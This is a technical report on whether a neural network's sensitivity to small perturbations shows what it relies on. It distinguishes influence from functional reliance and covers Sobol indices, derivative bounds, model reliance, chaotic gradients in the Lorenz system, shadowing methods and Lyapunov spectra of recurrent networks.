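# Does sensitivity to perturbation show what a neural network relies on?

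## Sensitivity, reliance and amplification defined

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers, or many repeated steps, of simple arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations. To find out what a network bases its output on, researchers often run a perturbation experiment, in which they change one input or activation slightly, run the network again and compare the two outputs. If the output changes a lot, they tend to conclude that the network uses whatever they changed. This inference works for many networks, but it is unreliable when a network enlarges nearly every small difference, because almost any change then produces a large response.

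Suppose a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, reads 200 daily temperatures and then makes a forecast. A researcher raises the third reading by a thousandth of a degree, and the forecast changes from 12 degrees to 25. Does this mean the network bases its forecasts on the third reading?

*A recurrent neural network without chaos* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2016) reports a similar case in a tiny LSTM (long short-term memory network, a recurrent design with gates that control what it stores) with two units, random weights and no input. Laurent and von Brecht made 100,000 copies of a starting state, each differing from it by at most one ten-millionth in each number, and ran every copy for 200 steps. The final states essentially filled the network's attractor, the set of states that its runs settle into. The change was to the starting state rather than to an input, but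 an early input can affect later steps only through the state, so the arithmetic from there on is the same. Since the network had no task, it would be odd to conclude that it relies on the seventh decimal place of its starting state.

### How a small change travels

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates the list whenever a new input arrives. In the plainest version, which Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, use for their exposition, the update is

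hₜ = φ(V hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where hₜ is the hidden state at step t, xₜ is the input, V and U are matrices of weights, b is a constant and φ is a fixed curve, often the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden state.

To follow a nudge through this, one needs the *Jacobian*: the matrix of derivatives of every output of a function with respect to every input. For a single step it is Jₜ = diag(φ′(aₜ)) V, where aₜ stands for everything inside the bracket above and diag places the slopes of φ along the diagonal of a matrix. Multiplying a tiny difference in the state by Jₜ gives the difference one step later. If the third temperature shifts the state by u₃, then the shift after the last reading is, to a first approximation,

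u₂₀₀ = J₂₀₀ ⋯ J₅ J₄ u₃

which is a product of 197 matrices. Small departures from 1 matter enormously in so long a product. If each step stretches the difference by a tenth, it ends up about 140 million times larger. If each step shrinks it by a tenth, about a billionth of it is left.

Each real step stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the next step may shrink the direction that the last one stretched. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) points out that the total stretch can never exceed the product of the largest stretches at each step, and can fall well short of it.

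A network without recurrence has no time steps, but its layers can be treated as time steps. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) uses this analogy to study how small changes to an input grow or shrink between the input and the output. Its exponents are average growth rates over a fixed number of layers. The analogy is loose because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, while a layered network applies a different function at each layer and stops after the last one. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) builds this difference into its definitions.

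The transformer, the design behind current language models, is a layered network with one feature that matters a good deal for perturbations. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes a layer as

x_next = x + f(x)

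where x holds the vectors of all the tokens and f is different in each layer. The Jacobian of this step is the identity matrix plus the derivative of f, so a difference in x reaches the next layer intact unless the layer's own addition enlarges it or cancels it. Within f, attention also lets a token's vector affect the vectors of later tokens. The layers number between 6 and about 100, by Farid's count, so there is no long run over depth in which a growth rate could settle down. When the model writes text, though, each new token joins the input for the next one, and a difference gets another chance to grow.

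### Three meanings of "depends on"

*Perturbation sensitivity* is how much a network's output changes per unit of change in an input or an internal activation. It varies with the input because the Jacobian changes with the network's state. Some definitions average over inputs to get a single number. For example, *Synaptic balancing* (2021) defines a recurrent network's sensitivity as its response to a small random nudge, averaged over the states the network visits during a task. Even then, the nudge is random noise, and its size and direction need not resemble any change that occurs while the network performs the task.

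"The forecast depends on the third reading" can mean that the forecast is sensitive to that reading, but it can also mean other things. The weakest claim, which this report calls *influence*, is that some change to the third reading changes the forecast, whether or not that change ever occurs in real weather. The nudge of a thousandth of a degree is enough to establish influence. Some researchers use influence to measure causation. *Non-linear correlations underlie linear response and causality* (2024) defines the strength of one variable's causal dependence on another as the first variable's total response, summed over all later time, to a push on the second.

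A more demanding claim is that the third reading accounts for much of the variation in the forecasts over the sequences the network normally receives. We can call this *variation reliance*. A reading can have a strong influence on the forecast without it. In a network that amplifies every change to its input, changing the third reading alone scrambles the forecast, but so does changing the fourth or the ninth, so somebody who knows only the third reading can predict almost nothing about the forecast.

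Engineers usually care about *task reliance*, which means that the forecasts get worse when the third reading's information is removed, for instance by swapping in the third reading from another year. Such a swap may change every forecast without changing the average error. A network can also show variation reliance without task reliance. If its forecasts follow a quirk of one weather station's thermometer, that quirk accounts for some of their variation, but removing it may well improve them.

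*Functional reliance* covers both variation reliance and task reliance. It is the degree to which a network's normal outputs, or its performance, depend on the information that a variable carries. It does not include bare influence.

Philosophers of biology have debated a similar question. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, asked what could justify biologists in treating genes as causes and the rest of the cell as background, when an organism's traits need both. His answer depends on which factors actually differ. In classical experiments on eye colour in fruit flies, many things could have changed a fly's eyes, including the absence of some protein later in development, but only one gene varied among the flies studied, and that fully explained the differences in colour. Waters calls the gene the actual difference maker and the other factors potential difference makers. In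 these terms, influence is potential difference making, and variation reliance is close to actual difference making.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepted the distinction but objected that what qualifies depends partly on which population the investigator chooses. In a population where some flies lacked the protein, the protein would have qualified too. The objection seems right, and it also applies to networks. A network may show strong variation reliance on the third reading in spring, when temperatures swing, and hardly any in a summer when they are steady, so a claim about functional reliance is incomplete unless the data are specified.

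The literature on explaining networks does not separate these meanings well. An *attribution* is a score for each input feature, meant to measure how much the feature mattered to an output. In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on such scores for image classifiers, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers use "attribution", "importance", "contribution" and "sensitivity" as synonyms. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) separates methods that score a feature by how the output responds when the feature is changed slightly from methods that score it by how much it helps prediction. It claims that its own method is the only one of the second kind that explains single outputs. That claim helps promote the new method, but if it is even roughly right, most explanations of single outputs measure something closer to influence than to task reliance.

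An input's derivative and its estimated contribution can give unrelated scores. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, which it did almost perfectly. They then scored the network's three inputs with several methods. One group of methods reports the derivative of the output, while another in effect multiplies that derivative by the input's value to estimate the input's contribution. When signs were included, the correlation between the two groups' scores was between −0.08 and 0.02, or effectively zero. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things and that there is no single true explanation for them all to approximate.

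*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Nielsen and colleagues similarly require an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the model's decision-making. Their test for this, which they call fidelity, is that removing the features with high scores should greatly reduce the network's performance. This tests task reliance, so an attribution can match the network's derivatives exactly and still fail.

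### Amplification without chaos

*Amplification* is the growth of a small difference as it passes through layers or time steps, whether or not the growth continues. *Chaos* is narrower, requiring a deterministic system whose states stay within bounds while nearby states separate exponentially on average. Two savings accounts with different balances and the same interest rate drift apart exponentially, but they are not chaotic because the balances grow without bound. A twelve-layer transformer might enlarge a difference at every layer and still not be chaotic, since it stops at the twelfth. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* notes that step-to-step growth is not enough to make an attractor chaotic, even within bounds. The argument about reliance mostly needs only amplification, not the extreme case of chaos, in which growth continues for as long as the system runs.

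The oldest test for chaos is to run two copies of a system from almost identical states and see whether they stay together. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on recurrent networks with fixed random connections, warns that in a chaotic system the gap between the copies stops growing once it is about as large as the attractor. A weakly chaotic system with a large attractor can therefore end with a bigger gap than a strongly chaotic system with a small one. The final gap can reveal chaos, but it does not measure how fast the copies separated.

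If the temperature network's forecast has changed "completely", the gap has probably reached its maximum, and a nudge to almost any other early reading would have produced the same maximum gap. The sizes of the responses then can't be used to rank the readings.

A classifier has to amplify some small differences, because two nearly identical pictures on either side of the line between "cat" and "dog" must get different labels. Amplification is therefore not a defect in itself. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* found that inputs with high growth rates form ridges that divide the regions the network assigns to different classes. A strong response to a nudge may mean that the input lies close to such a ridge, which doesn't establish whether the nudged feature usually decides the class.

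### What each side has right

The case for taking perturbation results at face value is stronger than the butterfly comparison suggests. In *Predictability*, his talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz (1972) pointed out that nobody can disturb the atmosphere and also learn what it would have done undisturbed. But a researcher can run a network with the same weights and input, with and without a perturbation, as often as needed. If the output changes every time, the perturbation must be the cause. On James Woodward's theory of causation, which Northcott and Waters both start from, a variable is a cause if changing it changes the effect in a stable way over some range of values. A reproducible response to an intervention is therefore a real causal dependence, even if the network is chaotic.

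In an amplifying network, the output really does depend on each of a great many variables, so finding that it depends on one of them does not single that one out. Lorenz made a similar point about the weather in the two propositions that opened his talk. If one flap of a butterfly's wings can help cause a tornado, so can every other flap, and so can the flaps of millions of other butterflies. And if a flap can help cause a tornado, "it can equally well be instrumental in preventing" one. Lorenz went on to propose that, over the years, tiny disturbances neither raise nor lower the number of tornadoes and at most change the order in which weather events occur. Similarly, each nudge to a network influences its output, but none of them need affect how good the outputs are on average.

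These positions are compatible, because one concerns influence and the other functional reliance. They leave open how much, and how evenly, the networks people use amplify perturbations. The evidence is mixed, but a good part of it is reassuring. In *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020) followed plain recurrent networks and LSTMs through training on practical tasks such as text generation, and found no chaotic behaviour at any stage, including before training. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, tended to correct itself after perturbations. A network also does not need chaos to handle text. Laurent and von Brecht designed a recurrent network that provably cannot be chaotic, and it predicted words in newspaper text almost as well as an LSTM with the same number of parameters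 (a perplexity, or measure of surprise, of 106.3 against 105.1, where lower is better).

Their most telling experiment used an LSTM with 228 units, trained on that same text. With all inputs set to zero, two runs that started within a ten-millionth of each other soon diverged. When the network read real words instead, two runs that started far apart converged after about 70 steps. The weights were the same in both cases, and whether the network magnified or erased a difference depended only on the input.

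## What a derivative can prove about dependence

Because the same network can magnify a small difference on one input and erase it on another, a derivative measured at a single input is a poor guide to the rest. Averaging the derivative over many inputs can help. Engineers who study large simulations, such as flood models, have done this for years under the name of global sensitivity analysis. They have shown that a variable with a small average derivative accounts for little of the output's variation, provided that the inputs meet certain conditions, but that a variable with a large one may still account for almost none.

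### Measures of sensitivity and of reliance

Suppose a function f has several inputs, which vary independently of one another. Call one of them x and all the others z, and let V be the variance of the output. The *derivative-based measure* of x is the mean of its squared derivative,

ν = E[(∂f/∂x)²]

where E is the average over the inputs. It condenses perturbation sensitivity into one number, and the squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling.

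The *total Sobol index*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of the output's variance that involves x. To compute it, hold z fixed, let x vary over its usual range and take the variance of the output. Then average that variance over z and divide by V:

S = E[Var(f | z)] / V

This index includes everything x contributes, even in combination with other inputs. A stricter index, the *main effect*, includes only the share of the variance that is predictable from x alone.

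There is an equivalent formula for the total index that amounts to an experiment. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, a survey of the field, use it to connect the index with derivatives. Run f twice with the same z but with two independent draws of x, called x and x′. Then

S = E[(f(x, z) − f(x′, z))²] / 2V

Like ν, the Sobol index measures the response to a perturbation, but the perturbation replaces x with another ordinary value, whereas ν measures the response to an infinitesimal change.

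Neither measure takes any account of whether the output is right. For that, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define *model reliance* as a ratio of losses, where a loss is any score for how wrong the predictions are:

MR = (loss after the swap) / (original loss)

The swap replaces x with an independent copy, which has the same distribution but carries no information about the right answer. In a data set, this means giving each example the x of another example and averaging the loss over all such pairs. An MR of 2 means the loss doubles, and an MR of 1 means the model does no worse without the information. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when a model treats x as a sign of high values but x is actually a sign of low ones. If the original loss is zero, the ratio is undefined, but the difference between the two losses is still defined.

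A common alternative is to retrain the model without x and compare the losses. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two different models and doesn't measure how much either relies on x. They also note that models can predict equally well while relying on quite different variables, so an MR describes one trained network and not the task it was trained on. In the terms introduced earlier, the two Sobol indices are versions of variation reliance, and MR measures task reliance.

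### Why a small average derivative is informative

To link ν and S, let u(x, z) be f(x, z) minus its average over x with z held fixed. Then u averages to zero over x for every z, has the same slope in x as f, and has a mean square of S × V.

The rest depends on a fact about functions of one variable, the Poincaré inequality. If a function g of x averages to zero, then

E[g²] ≤ C · E[(g′)²]

where the constant C depends only on how x is distributed. Roughly, a function that is nearly flat can't stray far from its own average. For x uniform on [0, 1], one can check this by writing g as a sum of cosine waves, a₁cos(πx) + a₂cos(2πx) + a₃cos(3πx) and so on. The mean of g² is then half of a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …. Differentiation multiplies the size of the k-th wave by kπ, so the mean of (g′)² is π²/2 times a₁² + 4a₂² + 9a₃² + …. That is at least π² times the mean of g², which makes C equal to 1/π².

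Apply the inequality to u for each z, average over z and divide by V:

S ≤ Cν / V

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss set out the argument in this form in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2018). The constant is (b − a)²/π² for an input distributed uniformly between a and b, and the input's variance for a normally distributed one. Sobol and Kucherenko had proved those two cases, and Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues extended the result to a much wider class of distributions in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (2012).

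The appeal of these bounds is that they are fast to compute. Reverse-mode differentiation, the method used to train neural networks, computes all the derivatives in at most four to six times the time of one model run, however many inputs the model has. Estimating the Sobol indices directly takes more runs as the number of inputs grows. An engineer can therefore compute the bounds first and discard every input whose bound is below, say, 5%.

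Kucherenko and Iooss illustrate this with a standard test function of eight inputs. The most important input had a total index of 0.788 and an upper bound of 3.83, which is uninformative because the index is a share and can't exceed 1. The fourth had an index of 0.0105 and a bound of 0.051, and each of the last four had an index of about 0.0001 and a bound of 0.0005. Every bound was nearly five times its index, but the small ones were still small enough to justify dropping those inputs. The bounds also ranked the inputs in the same order as the indices, though Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings can be very different for highly non-linear models.

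A small ν also limits task reliance. If the loss is squared error, the swap changes the output by at most √(2Cν) in root mean square, so it can't raise the root-mean-square error by more than that.

The inequality holds only under certain conditions on the inputs. Roustant and colleagues mention an input that is uniform on two separate intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Suppose the output is 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, with a smooth rise in the gap between them. The slope is zero at every value the input takes, yet the input completely determines the output, so no constant C makes the inequality hold. Something similar could happen in a classifier if a feature falls into two well-separated clusters and the network's output levels off within each. The average derivative would then be close to zero even though the feature decides the class.

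The basic inequality also assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels or words depend on one another. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the bounds to inputs that are dependent within blocks, as long as the blocks are independent, though so far only for certain families of distributions. Dependence between inputs complicates model reliance too, because the swap may create combinations that never occur. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version, which measures reliance on the information in x that the other inputs don't supply.

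### A fast ripple and a parity check

Now take a function in which sensitivity and reliance come apart:

f(x, n) = x + 0.01 sin(10000 n)

Let f(x, n) = x + 0.01 sin(10000n), with x uniform on [0, 1] and n independently uniform on [0, 2π]. The derivative with respect to x is 1 everywhere. The derivative with respect to n is 100 cos(10000n), which has a root mean square of 100/√2, so by this measure the output is about 71 times as sensitive to n as to x. But x contributes a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, while n contributes 0.01²/2, or 0.00005, which is about 0.06% of the output's variance.

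The inequality holds for n but is useless. The constant is (2π)²/π² = 4 and ν is 5,000, so the bound on n's share is 4 × 5,000 / 0.0834, or about 240,000. On [0, 1] the bound is exact only for a function that completes half a cosine wave over the input's whole range. The ripple completes 20,000 half-waves, so its bound is too high by a factor of 20,000², or 400 million. A smaller and faster ripple would have an even larger derivative and an even smaller share. A large ν establishes nothing about S except that it isn't exactly zero, which is bare influence.

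Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, show that giving slopes more weight in some parts of the input's range than in others can tighten the bound. In this example, the standard weight for linear functions lowers the bound for x from 1.22 to x's true share, but it lowers the bound for n only from about 240,000 to 197,000. Their method gives tight bounds when the output rises or falls steadily with the input, but here the output ripples as n changes.

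Large derivatives can also come from how an input is expressed. Roustant and colleagues add two independent standard normal variables. Each accounts for half of the variance, and the bound for each is exactly one half. They then replace each variable with its percentile and adjust the function so that the output stays the same. The Sobol indices don't change, but the derivative measure becomes infinite, because near the 0th and 100th percentiles a tiny change in percentile corresponds to a huge change in the original variable.

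A derivative can prove reliance if we know more about the slope. If the slope's absolute value is at least c throughout the range, then S is at least c² times the input's variance, divided by V. In the example, this bound gives x its full 99.94% but gives n zero, because the ripple's slope repeatedly passes through zero. Kucherenko and Song (2016) derived further lower bounds in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*. For a normally distributed input with mean zero, one of them shows that S is at least m² times the input's variance, divided by V, where m is the average slope with its sign included. A ripple adds almost nothing to m because its upward and downward slopes cancel.

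Model reliance (MR) distinguishes the two inputs. If the right answer is x, the original squared-error loss is 0.00005, all of it due to the ripple. Swapping n changes the ripple's phase but not the loss, so the MR for n is exactly 1. Swapping x raises the loss to about 0.167, so the MR for x is roughly 3,300.

A strong response to every input can reflect real dependence on every input. The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit flips the parity, whatever the other bits are, so computing the parity requires knowing every bit. With 20 random bits, swapping one for a fresh random bit changes the parity half the time, so the mean squared change is 1/2. V is 1/4, and the two-run formula gives each bit a total index of 1. The indices add up to 20 because each one counts the same variance. If a network gets the parity right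 99% of the time, the swap raises its error rate from 1% to 50%, an MR of 50.

A bit can only be changed by flipping it, which moves it across its entire range, so for random bits the response to a flip determines the total index exactly. The ripple could mislead only because n is continuous and can be changed by far less than its normal variation.

Even the total index can't distinguish a network that computes parity from one that merely scrambles its inputs. If every ordinary change of input produces an unrelated output, each input has a total index close to 1 and a main effect close to 0. The bits of a parity check have the same profile, because one bit alone gives no information about the answer. The loss can distinguish the two cases. If the scrambled part of the output is unrelated to the right answer, a swap leaves the average error unchanged and the MR stays at 1. If the outputs are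 accurate and still change completely with every input, the right answers must change in the same way, so the network does rely on every input.

### A slope of 0.96 and a gradient of 10¹⁰⁰

Chaotic systems produce ripples like the one in n without anybody putting them there. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, showed how far this can go with the Lorenz-63 system, which Higgs and colleagues' network learned to forecast. The system is a simplified model of a fluid between two plates, heated from below:

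dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = rx − y − xz
dz/dt = xy − bz

The variable z is related to the flow of heat between the plates, and r is proportional to the difference in their temperatures. Lea and colleagues fixed σ at 10 and b at 8/3 and asked how the average of z over a run changes when r goes up. This is a toy version of asking how more carbon dioxide affects the climate, which concerns averages rather than the weather on a given day.

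They first answered it directly by running the system at many values of r, spaced 0.005 apart, and plotting the average. With runs of about 131 time units, long enough for some 100 loops around the attractor, the plot was close to a straight line with a slope of 0.96, and the starting state made almost no difference.

Then they computed the derivative of the same average with respect to r, using the adjoint method, which is the same backward pass that gives the gradients of a neural network. On runs of 2.26 time units, or several loops, the derivative had peaks near 10,000 and −10,000. On the runs of 131 units, it was on the order of 10¹⁰⁰. These were the correct derivatives of the averages that the program computed for a given starting state and run length.

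A change in r shifts the state slightly at every step, and each shift is then multiplied by a long product of Jacobians. The size of the derivative grew exponentially with the length of the run, at a rate between 0.93 and 1.81 per time unit, depending on r. These rates matched the system's published Lyapunov exponents, the long-run rates at which tiny differences grow.

The nearly straight line can have such slopes because, under magnification, it has bumps. Lea and colleagues found that the height of these bumps shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the run's length. But the bumps get closer together much faster than they get lower, so their sides become steeper even as the plot looks smoother. Since z stays within a range of a few hundred units, a slope of 10¹⁰⁰ can only continue over changes in r smaller than about 10⁻⁹⁷, which are too small for anyone ever to make.

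The derivative can also have the wrong sign. When Lea and colleagues raised r from 57 to 57.175 on a run of several loops, the average of z went down, although raising r increases the average in the long run. The small change had sent the system along a very different path around much the same attractor, and that path happened to spend more time at low values of z. This lowered the average by more than the roughly 0.17 that the increase in r would add in the long run. Where the average falls like this as r rises, the derivative is negative, and a researcher who trusted it would conclude that heating the plate reduces the flow of heat.

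Very short runs avoid the explosion but give a different wrong answer, because r takes time to affect z. For a run of length τ that starts at x₀, the derivative is about x₀²τ²/6, which goes to zero as τ does and is unrelated to 0.96. Lea and colleagues cite a 1986 climate example in which Hall differentiated a ten-day run of an atmospheric model. He got a warming of 0.12 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide, compared with 1.5 to 4.5 degrees in models that let the oceans respond.

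They found a usable length in between. They cut the long run into 299 pieces of 0.44 time units, about one loop each, computed the derivative on every piece and averaged the results, keeping their signs. This recovered the slope to within roughly 10% and took no more computing than the single derivative that had come out at 10¹⁰⁰. It worked best for r between 40 and 65. At lower r the estimate was biased because the pieces were too short for the full effect to develop. Pieces of 0.66 units reduced that bias but gave more scattered estimates, and pieces of 0.1 units gave too low a slope at every r.

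Lea and colleagues doubted that the trick would work in a full climate model, where several chaotic processes run at different speeds and there may be no good middle length. They judged the most reliable method to be the direct one of changing a parameter by a realistic amount and running the system for long enough, though this requires a separate run for every parameter.

### Exploding gradient variance in machine learning

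Machine learning researchers ran into the same problem when they began to train controllers by differentiating through simulations. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) call it "the curse of chaos" in *PIPPS*. They used a standard task in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to swing a pole upright and balance it. They simulated 1,000 random runs of about 30 steps each, averaged the loss over the runs and differentiated that average with respect to the controller's parameters.

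Parmas and colleagues found that the gradient was accurate at one setting of the parameters, but its variance was about 400,000 times larger after they shifted the parameters some way in a fixed direction. They estimated that an accurate gradient there would have taken some 400 million runs. The gradient's direction had also become essentially random, so following it amounted to a random walk. Capping the gradient's size, the usual remedy for the numerical trouble that exploding gradients cause, does not correct its direction.

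The true average cost was smooth all the while. Two separate checks supported this. One compared the costs at parameter settings far enough apart for the ripples not to matter. The other was a different estimator, the *likelihood-ratio gradient*, which uses the identity

d/dθ E[φ(s)] = E[φ(s) · d log p(s; θ)/dθ]

Here s is a random state of the simulation, p(s; θ) is its probability density when the parameters are θ, and φ(s) is the resulting cost. The right-hand side contains the cost but not its derivative. In effect, the method samples states at random, records which ones have low costs, and calculates how to change θ to make those states more likely. Ripples in φ that are much finer than the spread of the states average out.

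Likelihood-ratio gradients need the states to vary, though, because otherwise there is little difference in cost to learn from. With a moderate amount of noise in the simulated system and one choice of cost function, training succeeded 96% of the time with likelihood-ratio gradients and 74% with ordinary ones. With a hundredth of that noise variance, the success rates were 57% and 69%. Parmas and colleagues got more consistent results from an algorithm that combines both kinds of gradient and gives more weight to whichever has the lower variance at each step.

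In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in three unrelated settings: a simulated four-legged robot, a learned optimiser (itself a small neural network), and discs packed into a box. In each case, the loss varied smoothly with the parameters after a few simulation steps but became jagged after many. Averaging over random variations made the loss smooth again, but at some parameter settings the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging the gradients still gives the right answer in principle, but the error of an average over N samples falls only as 1/√N, so the number of samples needed also grows exponentially. For the learned optimiser, however, many directions in parameter space were well behaved, and Metz and colleagues picked one of ten candidates to show the instability.

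They traced the explosion to the Jacobians. When the robot's controller started with ordinary random weights, the Jacobian at each step had many eigenvalues with magnitude greater than 1, so some directions stretched at each step. The product of the Jacobians then grew exponentially, and so did the gradient. When all the weights were a hundred times smaller, most of the eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient did not explode.

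To train a robot to walk, Metz and colleagues tried stopping the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. The full gradient over 400 steps never produced a useful controller, however they tuned the training. With very short passes, the robot learned to lunge forward and stay on its feet, but it walked only when the length fell within a narrow range in between. This is much the same compromise as the one-loop pieces in the Lorenz study, and it has the same weakness: the right range has to be found by trial.

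A designer who only wants good performance can choose an architecture with well-behaved gradients, and Metz and colleagues note that the LSTM was built with that aim. Networks that people have managed to train by gradient descent are therefore selected for well-behaved gradients. Their derivatives should be less extreme than those of the Lorenz system, at least on sequences about as long as the ones in training.

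### What shadowing repairs

In all these failures, the ordinary derivative compares two runs that start from the same state with slightly different parameter values. In a chaotic system the runs separate, and the separation swamps the effect of the parameter. For a suitable class of chaotic systems, shadowing methods instead compare the original run with a run of the changed system that starts from a different state and stays close to the original throughout, apart from slight differences in timing. The difference between the original run and this "shadow" is the lasting effect of the parameter, without the separation caused by chaos.

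Wang and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, *least squares shadowing*, in 2014. Write the system as du/dt = F(u, s), where u is the state and s the parameter, and let v be the derivative of the state with respect to s. Then v has to satisfy

dv/dt = (∂F/∂u)v + ∂F/∂s + ηF

where η allows the shadow to run slightly faster or slower than the original. This equation has a different solution for every starting value of v. The ordinary method sets v to zero at the start and η to zero throughout, and v then grows exponentially. Least squares shadowing leaves the starting value open and picks the solution that keeps the sum of v² and a multiple of η², added up over the run, as small as possible.

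Thakur and Nadarajah (2025), in *Adjoint of Least Squares Shadowing*, proved that the backward version of this calculation has exactly one solution and that its answer converges to the true sensitivity. The error eventually falls as one over the square root of the run length, so halving it takes a run four times as long. They tested the method on the Lorenz system with an added parameter that shifts the whole attractor along the z axis. The average of z shifts by the same amount, so the true sensitivity is exactly 1, and the errors shrank at the predicted rate. They note that the alternative method of averaging over many short pieces converges more slowly than ordinary random sampling.

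The proof also bears on Lea and colleagues' suspicion that the infinitely long average may be a continuous curve with no slope at any point. The mathematician David Ruelle had shown that the slope exists and is finite for uniformly hyperbolic systems, in which the directions around each state divide cleanly into ones that stretch, ones that shrink and the direction of motion. In these systems, the explosion therefore comes from differentiating a finite run and then lengthening it, rather than taking the long-run average before differentiating.

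Few real systems are known to be uniformly hyperbolic. When a system isn't, the shadow may be a run that the changed system would hardly ever produce, which would bias the answer. Thakur and Nadarajah leave open whether this matters in large systems or only in small test cases. The method also takes a lot of computation because it solves for all time steps at once. Lighter versions track only the directions that stretch, but this saves little computation when there are many of them. Metz and colleagues list shadowing as a possible remedy for machine learning, but observe that most work on it concerns differential equations rather than the discrete steps of a network.

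Shadowing also measures only how a long-run average responds to a setting that applies throughout the run. The long-run averages in these studies don't depend on the starting state, so their true sensitivity to a nudge to a single early input is zero, even though the ordinary derivative explodes for that nudge just as it does for r. But a network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from 200 readings doesn't output a long-run average. Its forecast depends on its state after the last reading, and shadowing removes exactly the differences in that state that an early nudge would cause.

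## Lyapunov exponents of recurrent networks

The effect of a small early change on the last hidden state depends on the product of the Jacobians in between. A *Lyapunov exponent* expresses that product as an average logarithmic growth rate per step. A tiny difference in the hidden state that grows by 10% per step on average has an exponent of ln 1.1, or about 0.095 per step, and one that shrinks by 10% per step has an exponent of ln 0.9, or about −0.105. Lyapunov exponents are the standard way to tell whether a recurrent network amplifies small differences, so it makes sense to check them before trusting a perturbation experiment.

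A network with N units has N exponents, because some directions grow faster than others. Imagine a tiny ball of states around the network's current state. After t steps, the Jacobians have deformed the ball into an ellipsoid with N axes. If σᵢ(t) is the factor by which the i-th longest axis has stretched, then

λᵢ = lim (1/t) ln σᵢ(t), as t → ∞

The *Lyapunov spectrum* is the list of all N exponents, from the largest, λ₁, to the smallest. Clark (2026) explains in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* that, under mild conditions, a theorem by Oseledets guarantees that the limits defining these exponents exist and are the same for all typical runs on the same attractor. A random nudge almost always has some component along the fastest-growing direction, so its growth rate eventually approaches λ₁. If the states stay bounded, a positive λ₁ is the usual sign of chaos.

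### The QR algorithm

The standard method for computing Lyapunov exponents, which Vogt and colleagues adapted to networks that take input data, follows N perpendicular vectors and repeatedly makes them perpendicular again. These vectors are the columns of a matrix Q, which starts as the identity. Multiplying hundreds of Jacobians together and measuring the result would lose the smaller exponents to rounding errors, because the fastest-growing direction dominates the product.

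1. Run the network for a while without recording anything. This warm-up brings the state onto the attractor and lets the arrows line up with the directions of growth.
2. Advance the state by one step and compute the Jacobian J there.
3. Multiply Q by J, which stretches and tilts the arrows.
4. Factor the result into a new Q, whose columns are again perpendicular and of length 1, and a matrix R with zeros below its diagonal. This is the QR decomposition. The first arrow keeps its new direction, the second loses any part that lies along the first, and so on. The i-th diagonal entry of R is the length that arrow i has left.
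5. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry to a running total for that arrow, and return to step 2. At the end, divide each total by the number of recorded steps.

The method works because the first arrow grows at the rate λ₁, and the area spanned by the first two arrows grows at λ₁ + λ₂. The part of the second arrow that remains after step 4 therefore grows at λ₂. The same reasoning gives the remaining exponents.

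Vogt and colleagues averaged the results over ten input sequences of 100 steps each, and the calculation took about 4% of the network's training time. Doing step 4 less often makes the calculation faster, but if the gaps are too long, rounding errors produce a false plateau at the bottom of the spectrum.

Two other quantities follow from the spectrum. The *attractor dimension* is the number of exponents, counted from the largest down, that add up to zero. If the exponents are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.5, the first three add up to 0.2, and adding two fifths of the fourth brings the sum to zero, so the dimension is 3.4. The *entropy rate* is the sum of the positive exponents, here 0.3. It measures how fast two states that were too similar to tell apart become distinguishable.

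### Chaos in random networks

Most of the theory concerns a model that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers introduced in 1988. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2023), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, write it as

τ dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ tanh(hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the state of unit i and τ is the time a unit takes to respond. The weights Vᵢⱼ are random, with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of g/√N. The network has no input, so its behaviour depends only on the coupling strength g. In the limit of very large N, all activity dies out if g is below 1. Above 1, the only stable behaviour is chaos, and there is no intermediate range of regular rhythms.

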